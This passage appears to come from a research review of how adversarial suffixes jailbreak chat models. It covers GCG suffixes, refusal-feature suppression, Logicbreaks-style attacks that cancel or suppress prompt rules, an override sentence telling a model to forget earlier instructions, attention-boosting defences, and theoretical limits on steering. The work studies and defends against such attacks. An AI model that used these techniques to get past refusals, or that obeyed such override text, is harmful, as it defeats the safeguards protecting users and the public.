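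$$P(s \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, s) = P(s, y \mid x)$$

which is the probability that the suffix and the agreement occur together. The best suffix is then whatever most plausibly stands between a request and a helpful reply. In the text that models learn from, this is rarely a row of code fragments. It is more often a reason for asking, a fictional setting or a description of the desired format. Real attacks weight the two goals differently, but any weight on readability pulls the search toward such phrases.

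When an optimizer isn't required to produce readable text, gibberish is the expected result even if readable strings would also work, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish. In Melamed and colleagues' experiments with harmless prompts, freedom from grammar helped. The garbled prompts found without a penalty on improbable text were better matches than those found with the penalty 70% of the time. Removing nearly half of the vocabulary, including most non-English tokens, made no significant difference, so the strange characters were unnecessary.

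### Fluent and gibberish strings inside the model

No study appears to have directly tested whether fluent and gibberish suffixes have the same internal effect. Such a test would need both kinds of suffix, optimized for the same model and equally successful.

Gibberish and readable tokens can both weaken refusal. In Qwen 1.8B, the gibberish suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied lowered the refusal signal, and the readable framing words in Yeo and colleagues' suffixes suppressed refusal features in Gemma and Llama. Yeo and colleagues also studied harmful requests that a language model had reworded to sound innocent. When the reworded requests succeeded, refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama than for the blunt versions, compared with only 18% and 10% when they failed. Fluent attacks can thus lower refusal activity too, but this may be all they have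 in common with the suffixes, because almost anything that gets these models to comply would probably lower it.

The comparison closest to a direct test suggests that GCG suffixes and readable jailbreaks work differently inside the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes in Gemma2-2B with other suffixes, including irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, and readable jailbreaks that forcefully told the model to agree and cooperate. The GCG suffixes hijacked attention more strongly than any of these. The agreement head that He and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B also responded to GCG but barely to the readable prompts from the genetic version of AutoDAN.

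However, the readable suffixes tested on Gemma2-2B were handwritten, and their success rate was not matched to that of the GCG suffixes. Their weaker hijacking might mean that fluent text works differently, or only that these suffixes were weaker attacks. Researchers could separate the two explanations by optimizing fluent suffixes for the same model until they succeed as often as GCG's. Yeo and colleagues' refusal features are already available for that model, so researchers could also check whether a gibberish suffix's effect depends on a few critical tokens, as it did for the readable ones, or is spread across the whole string.

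## A small transformer in which a suffix cancels a rule

A suffix can weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request or by adding a signal that opposes refusal. These two effects are hard to separate in a model with billions of parameters, but easier to see in a transformer small enough to work through by hand. In *Logicbreaks* (2025, first released in June 2024), Xue, Khare and colleagues designed such a transformer to follow if-then rules written in its prompt, then derived suffixes that make it break those rules.

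### Rules and correct inference

Their example comes from the video game Minecraft, where players craft items from other items. A sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick together give a fishing rod. With the letters A to F for sheep, wool, string, log, stick and fishing rod, the recipes are

$$A \to B, \qquad B \to C, \qquad D \to E, \qquad C \wedge E \to F$$

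where $\wedge$ means "and". The player starts with A and D. To find everything the player can make, forward chaining applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats until nothing new appears:

$$\{A,D\} \to \{A,B,D,E\} \to \{A,B,C,D,E\} \to \{A,B,C,D,E,F\}$$

Each set in this sequence is a proof state. Xue and colleagues define three properties of a correct sequence. It is monotone if no fact ever disappears. It is maximal if each state contains the conclusion of every rule whose conditions held in the previous state. It is sound if every new fact is the conclusion of such a rule.

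The only sequence with all three properties is the one that forward chaining produces. Soundness means that a state contains only what the rules allow, and the other two properties mean that it leaves nothing out. Any error in inference therefore violates at least one of the three, so attacks on each property cover every kind of error.

### How one layer applies the rules

The model represents a rule as a vector with two halves. The first half, $\alpha$, has a 1 for each condition, and the second half, $\beta$, has a 1 for each conclusion. For $D \to E$, these are 000100 and 000010. The model also represents the known facts as a rule, with no conditions and a second half of 100100. After each step, the model appends the new state in the same form and runs again, much as a chat model appends each token it writes.

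A single attention head finds the rules that apply. The last position holds the current state $s$, and the head gives each rule the score

$$\lambda\,(s - \mathbf{1})^{\top}\alpha$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\lambda$ is a large number. The entries of $s - \mathbf{1}$ are 0 for known facts and −1 for unknown ones. A rule therefore scores 0 if all its conditions hold and $-\lambda$ or less if any is missing. After the softmax, the applicable rules share nearly all the attention equally. The head copies their conclusions, and the residual stream adds these to the current state. Leaving out the scaling that makes up for the softmax, the result is

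$$\tilde{s} = s + \sum_{\alpha \subseteq s} \beta$$

where $\alpha \subseteq s$ means that the rule's conditions all hold in $s$. Several rules may have the same conclusion, so a coordinate can exceed 1. The MLP fixes this by clamping values of 1/3 or less to 0 and values of 2/3 or more to 1.

Xue and colleagues prove that one layer with one head can carry out forward chaining this way for any set of rules, using vectors with only twice as many entries as there are propositions. The proof requires a maximum prompt length, because the weights depend on that maximum.

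The model is vulnerable because it uses addition where logic uses "or", so a negative term can cancel a positive one. Under "or", once one rule has made E true, no other rule can make it false.

### Cancelling the stick

To suppress the rule $D \to E$, the attacker appends two vectors. The first has the rule's condition, D, but the conclusion $-E$. The second restates the facts A and D, because the model takes the current state from the last position, which the first vector would otherwise occupy.

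Both the real rule and the false one apply, since D is known. At coordinate E, the sum is

$$\tilde{s}_E = \underbrace{0}_{\text{current state}} + \underbrace{1}_{D \to E} - \underbrace{1}_{\text{suffix}} = 0$$

The scaling doesn't change this, because the head gives both rules equal attention. The suffix stays in the prompt, so the same cancellation happens at every step. The model still derives wool and string, but never the stick that the fishing rod (F) requires. Inference therefore stops at A, B, C and D, even though the suffix contains nothing about F.

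This cancellation is precise, but a redundant recipe would easily defeat it. If a second recipe also produced a stick from the starting items, the sum would be $0 + 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, and E would remain.

The other two attacks use a first vector with no conditions, so it always applies. Fact amnesia erases a fact by subtracting a large number $\kappa$ from that fact's coordinate. To erase A, the suffix has to cancel the 1 already in the current state and a 1 from each of the two copies of the facts in the prompt, so $\kappa = 3$ brings the sum to 0. State coercion adds $\kappa$ to the coordinate of every fact in a state the attacker has chosen and subtracts $\kappa$ from all the other coordinates.

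| Attack | Property broken | Resulting states |
|---|---|---|
| Fact amnesia, erasing A | Monotone | {A, D} → {B, D, E} → {B, C, D, E} |
| Rule suppression, blocking D → E | Maximal | {A, D} → {A, B, D} → {A, B, C, D} |
| State coercion, forcing F | Sound | {A, D} → {F} |

Forgetting A has little effect here because the model has already used it to derive wool, so it can still derive the fishing rod one step later.

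### Taking attention from a rule

In the hand-built model, the suffix opposes a rule without needing to distract from it. A trained model can also be vulnerable to distraction. Ignoring a bias term, suppose that a head in state $s$ gives a rule the score $s^{\top}M\alpha + s^{\top}N\beta$, where $M$ and $N$ are blocks of its learned weights. The attacker wants a false rule with conclusion $-\beta$ to score higher:

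$$s^{\top}M\alpha_{\text{atk}} - s^{\top}N\beta \;>\; s^{\top}M\alpha + s^{\top}N\beta$$

The attention-suppression theorem says that a suitable $\alpha_{\text{atk}}$ exists whenever $M$ is invertible. In that case, the attacker can choose $\alpha_{\text{atk}}$ so that every entry of $M\alpha_{\text{atk}}$ equals some number $c$. The first term is then $c$ times the number of known facts. Everything else in the inequality is bounded, so a large enough $c$ works for every state with at least one fact. (The published theorem multiplies the rule and the state in the opposite order, which changes the block of weights that must be invertible but not the argument.)

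The false rule is a single vector that both takes attention from the real rule and opposes it by contributing $-\beta$. Invertibility is a mild assumption, since trained matrices are rarely exactly singular. However, in the theorem the attacker can use any real numbers for $\alpha_{\text{atk}}$, while an attacker limited to tokens in the vocabulary has far fewer choices.

### Attacking trained reasoners

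Xue and colleagues then trained small models on the same task to see whether the attacks worked on learned weights. They used the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with only one layer and one attention head. Each prompt had 32 rules, of which six led from the starting fact to further conclusions and the rest were distractors. The models learned to predict every coordinate of three successive states with high accuracy, provided their vectors were at least as long as in the hand-built model.

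The hand-derived suffixes failed at first because GPT-2's layer normalization rescales activations, which shrinks the very large values these attacks rely on. Repeating the attack vector counteracted this, and fact amnesia and rule suppression then succeeded at high rates, but state coercion still failed. As the number of copies grew, the model's next state depended less on the original prompt, but it did not become the state the attacker wanted.

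Optimized suffixes did better. For each attack, the researchers used gradients to find two vectors that would produce a chosen wrong sequence over three steps.

| Propositions | Fact amnesia succeeds | Rule suppression succeeds | State coercion succeeds | Attention to suppressed rule, without suffix | With suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 100% | 57% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
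| 48 | 100% | 100% | 74% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 76% | 0.29 | 0.16 |

These suffixes partly resemble the hand-derived ones. In the fact amnesia suffixes, the entries for the fact to be forgotten were five to eight times as large as the others. But the paper reports only their size, not their sign, so the result doesn't confirm that they were negative.

The rule suppression suffixes reduced the attention on the rule by between a third and a half, as the theorem would suggest. A rule that keeps at least half of its attention can still contribute a good deal, so the suffixes may also have cancelled part of its remaining contribution. Measuring what each vector added to the suppressed coordinate would show how much of the effect came from reduced attention and how much from cancellation.

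### Real tokens in GPT-2

All of these suffixes are vectors that can't be typed as text. To test strings of real tokens, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the full 12-layer GPT-2 on Minecraft recipes written in English. They trained three versions, on prompts that needed up to one, three or five steps, and each answered at least 85% of new prompts correctly. They then used GCG to search for suffixes that caused each kind of error. An attack counted as successful only if the model left out the steps the attack targeted and got the others right.

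| Maximum steps | Fact amnesia | Rule suppression | State coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 29% | 100% |
| 3 | 14% | 23% | 100% |
| 5 | 21% | 11% | 100% |

State coercion was the hardest attack on the small reasoners but the easiest here, probably because of how the researchers set up the search. The model only had to begin its response with one fixed sentence about a nonexistent recipe, which is the kind of task GCG was designed for. Each suffix also had to work on only one prompt, compared with five in the other two attacks.

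When an attack suppressed a rule, attention to that rule fell sharply. At layer 8, it fell from 0.95 to 0.32 in the one-step task, from 0.95 to 0.18 in the three-step task and from 0.97 to 0.08 in the five-step task. This agrees with the theory, but the measurement leaves the cause unclear. Each number is the highest attention from any head to any token of the rule across as many as 256 generation steps. Without a suffix, the model writes that it has wool and can therefore make string, and it presumably attends to that recipe as it does so. In a successful attack, the model never writes this sentence, so the maximum could be lower because the model skipped the rule, rather than the lower attention causing the skip.

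A fairer comparison would give both runs the same text up to the point where the rule should apply and measure attention there. It would also include prompts with a random suffix, since the study compared attacked prompts only with prompts that had no suffix.

The suffixes also repeated words from the attack's target. On average, 53% to 57% of the target's key words appeared in successful coercion suffixes, and about two-thirds in those for fact amnesia. Xue and colleagues argue that this overlap is very unlikely to be chance, given a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. But their search could use only tokens found in the Minecraft data, which makes chance matches more likely.

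For coercion, the repeated words fit the theory, in which the suffix should add the facts that the attacker wants. They also fit a language model's ordinary tendency to reuse words from its prompt. For fact amnesia, the suffix should, in theory, supply a negative value at the fact to be forgotten, and it is unclear why the word "wool" would act as a negative value for wool. A simpler explanation is that the search's target sentence began with the statement that the player has wool.

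Replacing the repeated words with "and" left only 22% to 25% of the successful amnesia suffixes and 2% to 10% of the successful coercion suffixes working. The repeated words therefore mattered, but Cherepanova and Zou found that most tokens in such strings do. Replacing the same number of other tokens would show whether the repeated words matter more than the others.

Linear probes give some support to the idea that GPT-2 stores a list of facts, as the hand-built model does. Probes on the last token's activation could predict which items the player could craft. When a suffix was present, they tended to predict the attacker's false state instead. However, the researchers probed the model after it had finished its reasoning, so the probes may have detected information already in the answer.

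### Fifteen prompts in Llama

There is much less evidence from larger models. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, Xue and colleagues wrote three rules unrelated to safety. Under one rule, the model had to answer any question about sweet potatoes by saying it knew only about regular potatoes. With five questions per rule, they had 15 prompts.

GCG failed on four of the five prompts tested, so the experiment used one handwritten sentence that told the model to forget its earlier instructions. This sentence worked on every prompt. Attention to the rule fell at many layers, for example from 0.98 to 0.44 at layer 16 of Llama-3. This result came from a readable command, not an optimized string. It also has the same timing problem as the GPT-2 result, because a model that obeys the rule has to copy the prescribed answer from it.

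### From written rules to trained refusals

Xue and colleagues call the connection between their theory and large models correlational. They also note that they studied only rules written in the prompt, which limits how far their account applies to jailbreaks. When a chat model learns to refuse in training, the rule exists only in its weights, so a suffix cannot work by drawing attention away from the rule's text.

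The suffix can draw attention away from the request, which corresponds to a fact in the small model. On that reading, fact amnesia resembles the lost-signal hypothesis, in which the model stops representing the request as harmful. Rule suppression resembles the unused-signal hypothesis, in which the harm signal remains but something cancels its effect on refusal. State coercion resembles forcing an agreeing first sentence. The theory shows that one simple mechanism can fail in all three ways, but it can't show which failure occurs in a real chat model.

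Xue and colleagues also assume, without showing it, that real tokens may supply the negative values the theory needs. Later measurements make this more plausible. Yeo and colleagues found that individual suffix tokens reduce the activity of refusal features, and Yin and colleagues found that attack text pushes some early heads below their level on harmless requests. Neither study found a token that subtracts the conclusion of one particular rule.

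A single layer is also a poor guide to how larger networks apply rules. *A Implies B* (2024) traced this process in Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models as they solved puzzles much like the Minecraft one. Different groups of attention heads found the relevant rule, moved its information to a later position, processed the facts and chose the answer. Three-layer models trained on the same puzzles mixed these steps, so even a small model that learns the task may solve it differently from a large one.

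*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division by depth in Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral. The facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expressions in middle layers and the question in late layers. A suffix could interfere with any of these stages, and lower attention to the rule would be only one possible sign of interference. Still, every layer of these models adds its output to the residual stream, so a negative term could offset a positive one at each stage, as it can in the small model.

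### Restoring attention to the rules

The most direct follow-up intervenes on attention, which the original study only measured. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add a constant $B$ to the attention scores of the instructions. This multiplies the weight of each rule by $e^B$ relative to the suffix. In the Minecraft example, again leaving out the scaling, $n$ copies of the cancelling vector now give

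$$\tilde{s}_E = 0 + e^{B} - n$$

With $B = 1$, one copy leaves E at about 1.7, and the attacker needs three copies to remove it. With $B = 2.5$, the attacker needs twelve.

Guardieiro and colleagues tested this on the trained one-layer reasoners. As $B$ increased, fact amnesia and rule suppression required more copies of the suffix, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. The hand-derived version of state coercion still did not reliably produce the chosen state.

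Their theory also predicts when the protection should fade. If $m$ instruction rules and $k$ other vectors apply, the suffix strength needed for fact amnesia grows by at least a factor of

$$\frac{m\,e^{B} + k}{m + k}$$

The count $k$ includes every state the model has written so far. With $m = 2$ and $B = 2.5$, the factor is about 5.5 when $k = 3$ but 1.7 when $k = 30$. A long answer can therefore reduce the advantage that the boost gives the rules.

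The experiment shows that attention to the rules affects whether these attacks succeed. It doesn't show that the suffixes worked by taking that attention away, since a stronger rule is also harder to cancel. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) has the same limit. It restored attention to safety rules in the system prompt of Qwen-VL, a model that also reads images, and cut the success rate of adversarial images from 88% to 26%.

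In one experiment involving trained refusals, Guardieiro and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to begin its reply by agreeing and to answer even if the answer might be harmful. The instruction never worked by itself, but when they increased attention to it, the model gave harmful answers 59.4% of the time. Extra attention to an attacker's text can thus help overcome a refusal that exists only in the weights. This agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that rewarding attention to a suffix makes it work on more requests. But adding a random vector to the model's activations produced harmful answers 82.5% of the time on the same tests, so a high rate is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

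The one-layer reasoner could help test whether findings about rules written in the prompt also apply to rules learned in training. Researchers could train the model to apply $D \to E$ without ever including the rule in a prompt, then search for a suffix that stops it from deriving E. The suffix could not work by drawing attention away from a written rule, so it would have to hide D or offset E. In a model this small, researchers could tell which by checking the sum at each coordinate.

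## How far a few tokens can steer a model

The attacks on the one-layer reasoner work easily when the attacker can append any vector, but a real suffix is a short string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Theory on how far such strings can steer a model mostly covers simpler models or idealized attackers, so each result is useful only to the extent that its assumptions hold for real models and attacks.

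### What one attention layer allows

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studied prefixes, which are tokens or learned vectors placed before existing content. They assume that the model's weights are fixed and consider a single attention layer, where the content's input vectors are the same with or without the prefix. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ pays to content token $j$, and let $o_i$ be the head's output. If a prefix vector $s$ takes a share $a_i$ of the attention, then

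$$A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad o'_i = (1-a_i)\,o_i + a_i\,W_V s$$

where $W_V$ is the head's value matrix. Every content token loses the same proportion of its attention, as in the earlier one-head softmax calculation. If a head gives 60% of its attention to "bomb" and 15% to "make", a prefix that takes half of the total leaves them with 30% and 7.5%. No prefix can make that head favor "make". Apart from shrinking the original output, the prefix can only add a multiple of the fixed vector $W_V s$.

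Experiments on toy models illustrate the limit. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all the weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a learned prefix never succeeded. But a prefix could select among skills the model already had. When a model had learned four tasks and nothing indicated which one to perform, a prefix raised its accuracy on the chosen task from about 25% to at least 90%. In a 40-layer model, a prefix could also combine two known skills (93% accuracy) but could not teach the model to count repeated digits (1%).

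Petrov and colleagues infer that safety training hides unwanted skills instead of removing them, since adversarial prompts can still bring them out. This is plausible for jailbreaks because the model usually already has the skills it needs to answer.

Unlike a prefix, a suffix cannot change the request's own vectors. But it can attend to the request, so in later layers the suffix's vectors depend on what the user asked, and what they add at the template tokens can vary with the request. For this reason, Petrov and colleagues do not extend their limit to ordinary suffixes and leave open whether suffixes can do more than prefixes.

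The limit on relative attention also disappears in later layers. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates the result with the same restriction to one layer. By the next layer, a suffix can have changed the template token's query from $q$ to $q'$. If $d$ is the number of entries in a key, the relative attention to two request tokens then becomes

$$\frac{A'_{j}}{A'_{m}} = \frac{A_{j}}{A_{m}}\;e^{(q'-q)\cdot(k_j-k_m)/\sqrt{d}}$$

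Suppose "bomb" originally gets four times as much attention as "make", and the new query lowers its score by 2 relative to "make". The ratio falls to $4e^{-2}$, or about 0.54, so "make" now gets nearly twice as much attention as "bomb". *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that learned prefixes change attention patterns considerably in real language models, and that longer prefixes change them more.

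### Which outputs a short string can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) use control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system. They call an output reachable from a given text if adding at most $k$ tokens can make the model produce it, assuming the model always picks its most likely next token.

Their theorem covers a single attention layer and assumes a maximum length for the added vectors. Take the layer's output at one position without any added tokens, and let $y_\perp$ be the part of it that is perpendicular to the desired output. The added tokens have to cancel this part, and they cannot do so if

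$$\lVert y_\perp \rVert > k\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \frac{e^{\alpha}\,v_{\max}}{g}$$

Here $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the attention score of an added token, $v_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the length of its value vector, and $g$ is the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the existing tokens.

For example, suppose the existing text has ten tokens, each with a score of 0, so $g = 10$, and both limits are 1. Then $\gamma$ is about 0.27. If $y_\perp$ has a length of 2, seven added tokens can't reach the desired output, but eight might. If added tokens could score as high as 5, $\gamma$ would be about 15, and the theorem would not rule out reaching the output with a single token. The limits come from the most that each weight matrix can stretch any vector, so the bound may be very loose in practice.

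The theorem can only show that an output is unreachable. To find reachable outputs, Bhargava and colleagues searched for strings of up to ten tokens to place before passages from Wikipedia, using GCG for strings of four or more. They tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, and each search targeted a single output token.

| Target token | Models | Reached with at most ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
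| The passage's real next token | All three | Over 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | All three | At least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | Falcon-7B | 46% |

The first row is the least surprising, because a model may predict the real next token without help. In the third row, a target's original rank was only weakly related to the number of prompt tokens needed to reach it. The search sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. The true rates could be higher than those in the table, since a failed search does not prove that no string would work.

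These passages involved no refusals, and the strings came before the text. Still, the results suggest that making an agreeing first word very unlikely is weak protection by itself. Qi and colleagues found that much of what safety training does is make such a first word very unlikely.

### Behaviors that keep some probability

A jailbreak has to change much more than one token. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a result about a model's behavior as a whole. They assume that the model's distribution over text is a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

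$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

(This $\alpha$ is a weight, unrelated to the attention score above.) They score behavior from −1 to 1 and assume that $P_-$ averages no more than some negative value $\gamma$ after any prompt. They also assume that $P_-$ stays distinguishable from $P_+$, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than $\beta$ for each further sentence of text drawn from $P_-$. Under these conditions, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

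$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The prompt works by shifting the weights of the mixture. Each sentence typical of $P_-$ multiplies the odds that the text comes from that component by roughly $e^{\beta}$. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of about two in a billion ($\log 1/\alpha = 20$), with $\beta = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Then $n$ is about 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If the developer samples 100 replies and keeps the best behaved, this adds $\log 100$ to the bracket and raises $n$ only to 2.8. A safety instruction at the start of the prompt is a stronger defence, because the length in the theorem then grows in proportion to the length of the instruction.

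The theorem assumes that the bad behavior belongs to a component that persists after any prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest. A language model may not meet this assumption even though the softmax gives every possible reply some probability, because a scattering of unlikely harmful replies need not form such a component.

Nobody can extract $P_-$ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to be disagreeable and used it as a substitute. They gave the original model sentences written by the copy. After about three sentences, the original began to behave like the copy, roughly as predicted from the estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The default safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The estimate of $\beta$ was about five times higher for the chat model than for its base model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that safety training may make bad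 behavior rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

The prompts in this experiment were several readable sentences in the style of the bad behavior, very different from a GCG suffix. The same reasoning covers gibberish in principle, since a suffix $s$ after request $x$ shifts the mixture toward $P_-$ whenever $P_-(s \mid x)$ is much larger than $P_+(s \mid x)$, even if both are tiny. But the theory gives no reason to expect optimized suffixes to have this property, and no one can measure it without access to the two components.

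In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) take a similar Bayesian view, treating a prompt as evidence about which training task the model faces. They conclude that for some target tasks, prompting is not enough and the weights must change. This agrees with Petrov and colleagues' finding that prefixes mostly select or combine existing skills.

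*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that if one attack prompt works, infinitely many do, because an attacker can always lengthen it by adding harmless text and an instruction to ignore that text. This holds only if the model obeys the added instruction and accepts prompts of any length. Real models limit prompt length, so the number of working prompts is finite, though still enormous.

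### Vectors compared with tokens

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output an attacker can dictate word for word. The attacker changes the vectors of the first $a$ tokens, just after the model has converted the tokens into vectors, and tries to force a random sequence of output tokens. The longest sequence that the attack can force half of the time is approximately

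$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of each vector's entries that the attacker controls, $n$ is the number of different texts on which the same change must work, and $\kappa$ is a constant for each model. In Pythia-70M, a very small base model, $\kappa$ is about 24. Control over half the entries of two vectors is therefore enough to dictate about 24 tokens for one text, or six tokens for each of four texts. In Pythia-1.4B, a single vector is enough for roughly 120 tokens.

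Fort attributes this power to the size of the space the attacker controls. If an attacker always needs the same number of bits to fix one output bit, $\kappa$ should grow in proportion to the number of entries in a vector. The measurements fit this prediction only loosely. Pythia-2.8B's vectors have more entries than Pythia-1.4B's, but its $\kappa$ is smaller (105). Phi-1 has a $\kappa$ of only 43, even though its vectors have as many entries as Pythia-1.4B's.

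Attackers limited to real tokens have far less control. As Petrov and colleagues point out, $k$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ can lead to at most $V^k$ different outputs if the model always picks its most likely next token. There are $V^t$ possible outputs of $t$ tokens, so the fraction that $k$ tokens can force is at most

$$\frac{V^k}{V^t} = V^{\,k-t}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, 20-token suffixes can force at most one in 50,000 of all possible 21-token outputs, because there are 50,000 times as many outputs as suffixes. The practical limit is stricter, since Fort had to replace about eight input tokens in Pythia-70M for each output token he wanted to force.

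At that rate, a ten-token opening would need about 80 suffix tokens, yet GCG often produces an agreeing opening with 20. This is probably because Fort's targets were random, while an agreeing opening is ordinary text in which each word makes the next more predictable. Cherepanova and Zou likewise found that random targets were by far the hardest for GCG. A jailbreak also doesn't need one exact reply, so limits on forcing exact strings do little to protect a model.

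Distance between the altered vector and the output also gives little protection. In Pythia-70M, separating them by up to 100 random tokens made no visible difference, and with 2,000 tokens in between, one vector could still force about eight output tokens. The few template tokens after a suffix should therefore be no obstacle, at least to an attack that alters vectors.

### Misleading a linear transformer

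Proofs about attacks and defenses are easier for linear transformers, which leave out the softmax. Researchers often train them on regression problems. Each prompt contains $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$, followed by a new input $x_q$ whose answer the model must predict.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied a one-layer linear transformer trained in this way. Such a model learns to carry out one step of gradient descent, a standard method for fitting a line to data. With a single input variable, scaled to have a variance of 1, its prediction is approximately

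$$\hat{y} = x_q \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i y_i$$

An attacker can provably make this model produce any prediction by changing a single example. Suppose the true rule is $y = 2x$ and the prompt has four examples with inputs of 1 or −1. Each product $x_i y_i$ is then 2, so for $x_q = 1$ the model correctly predicts 2. To make it predict −10, the attacker needs the four products to add up to −40. The other three examples contribute 6, so changing the answer of an example with input 1 from 2 to −46 is enough. A more robust method would discard −46 as an outlier, but this model adds it in. The small transformer that followed written rules was vulnerable for the same reason.

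Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) object in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that real attackers can't use arbitrarily large numbers, because they have to choose from a limited vocabulary. In their version, the attacker appends $M$ examples and can change each input only by a limited amount. They adversarially train the model on attacked prompts with $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples each, then test it against attacks with $M_{\text{test}}$ altered examples.

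They assume that neither number is large compared with the number of original examples, $N$, and that the allowed change grows with the square root of the number of input variables, $d$. The model's average error under attack is then at most of the order of

$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

Only the last term depends on the lengths, and it stays constant if $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ does. Doubling the training length from 20 to 40 therefore keeps the bound the same when the attack grows fourfold, from 30 to 120. The bound guarantees a degree of protection, but because it is an upper bound, it doesn't show that longer attacks do more damage.

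Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. In every model, GCG's success rate rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ (correlation above 0.7), where $M_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the attack suffix and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the length of the training suffix. Training on 20-token suffixes took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 for 50-token suffixes, and cut the success of attacks of every length by at least 30%.

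The correlation does not show that the square root is the right power, because the ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ without the root would also rise with longer attacks and fall with longer training. Comparing how well different powers fit the data would be a stronger test. The theory concerns errors in regression rather than refusals, so its link to chat models is an analogy.

Fu and colleagues also tested attacks that don't use a suffix. Training Vicuna-7B on 20-token suffixes cut PAIR's success rate from 84% to 42%, but with 50-token suffixes the rate was 55%. They suggest that suffixes and PAIR's readable prompts may work through different mechanisms. But readable attacks don't all respond to this training in the same way, since the success rate of DeepInception, which uses nested fiction, fell to 0% with 20-token training.

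### Physics models of repeated attempts

Two studies from 2026 borrow from statistical physics to predict how success grows with the number of attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, assume that each harmful request has its own fixed probability of a safe reply, and that these probabilities have a maximum of $e^{-\mu}$. They also assume that the share of requests close to that maximum follows a power law with exponent $\nu$. The chance that all $k$ sampled replies are safe is then approximately

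$$1-\Pi_k \approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

for large $k$, where $C$ is a constant. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and failures of the attack become rarer only slowly. With $\nu = 0.5$, going from 10 to 100 samples makes them about 3 times rarer. If the attack leaves even the safest request with some risk, so that $\mu = 0.05$, they become about 285 times rarer.

Halder and colleagues derive the same two patterns from a spin glass, a physical system with many separate low-energy states. Each state represents a reply, and a suffix acts like a field that pulls the system toward unsafe replies. A weak field produces the slow pattern, and a strong field produces the fast one. GCG suffixes produced the fast pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, while a stronger GPT model still showed the slow pattern under attack.

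In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the fast pattern. Biroli models attacks that repeatedly alter a prompt at random and face a barrier of random height on each attempt. Biroli's model predicts neither a fixed power law nor a true exponential stage. The apparent exponential could come from testing a limited number of requests. After enough attempts, nearly all remaining failures come from the hardest request in the set, and the chance that every attempt on it has failed falls exponentially. A suffix that makes every request easier would bring this stage forward, which could look like the change that Halder and colleagues attribute to a strong field. Repeating the test on larger sets of requests would help distinguish these explanations, because an exponential caused by set size should then appear later.

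The barrier model correctly extrapolated from 100 attempts to 10,000 on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. But Biroli excludes GCG from the barrier model because GCG's attempts are not independent.

### Existence, length and mechanism

These results answer different questions, and few of them address what a suffix does inside a chat model.

| Result | Proves that an attack exists | Limits its length | Bears on the mechanism in chat models |
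|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | No | No | Yes, within one attention layer |
| Bhargava and colleagues, theorem | No | Gives a minimum, in tokens | Yes, within one attention layer |
| Wolf and colleagues | Yes, if the mixture assumptions hold | Gives a sufficient length, in sentences | No |
| Fort | No, but finds attacks by experiment | Measures it for exact outputs | No |
| Anwar and colleagues | Yes, for a linear transformer | One altered example is enough | By analogy |
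| Fu and colleagues | No | Bounds the error for a given length | By analogy |
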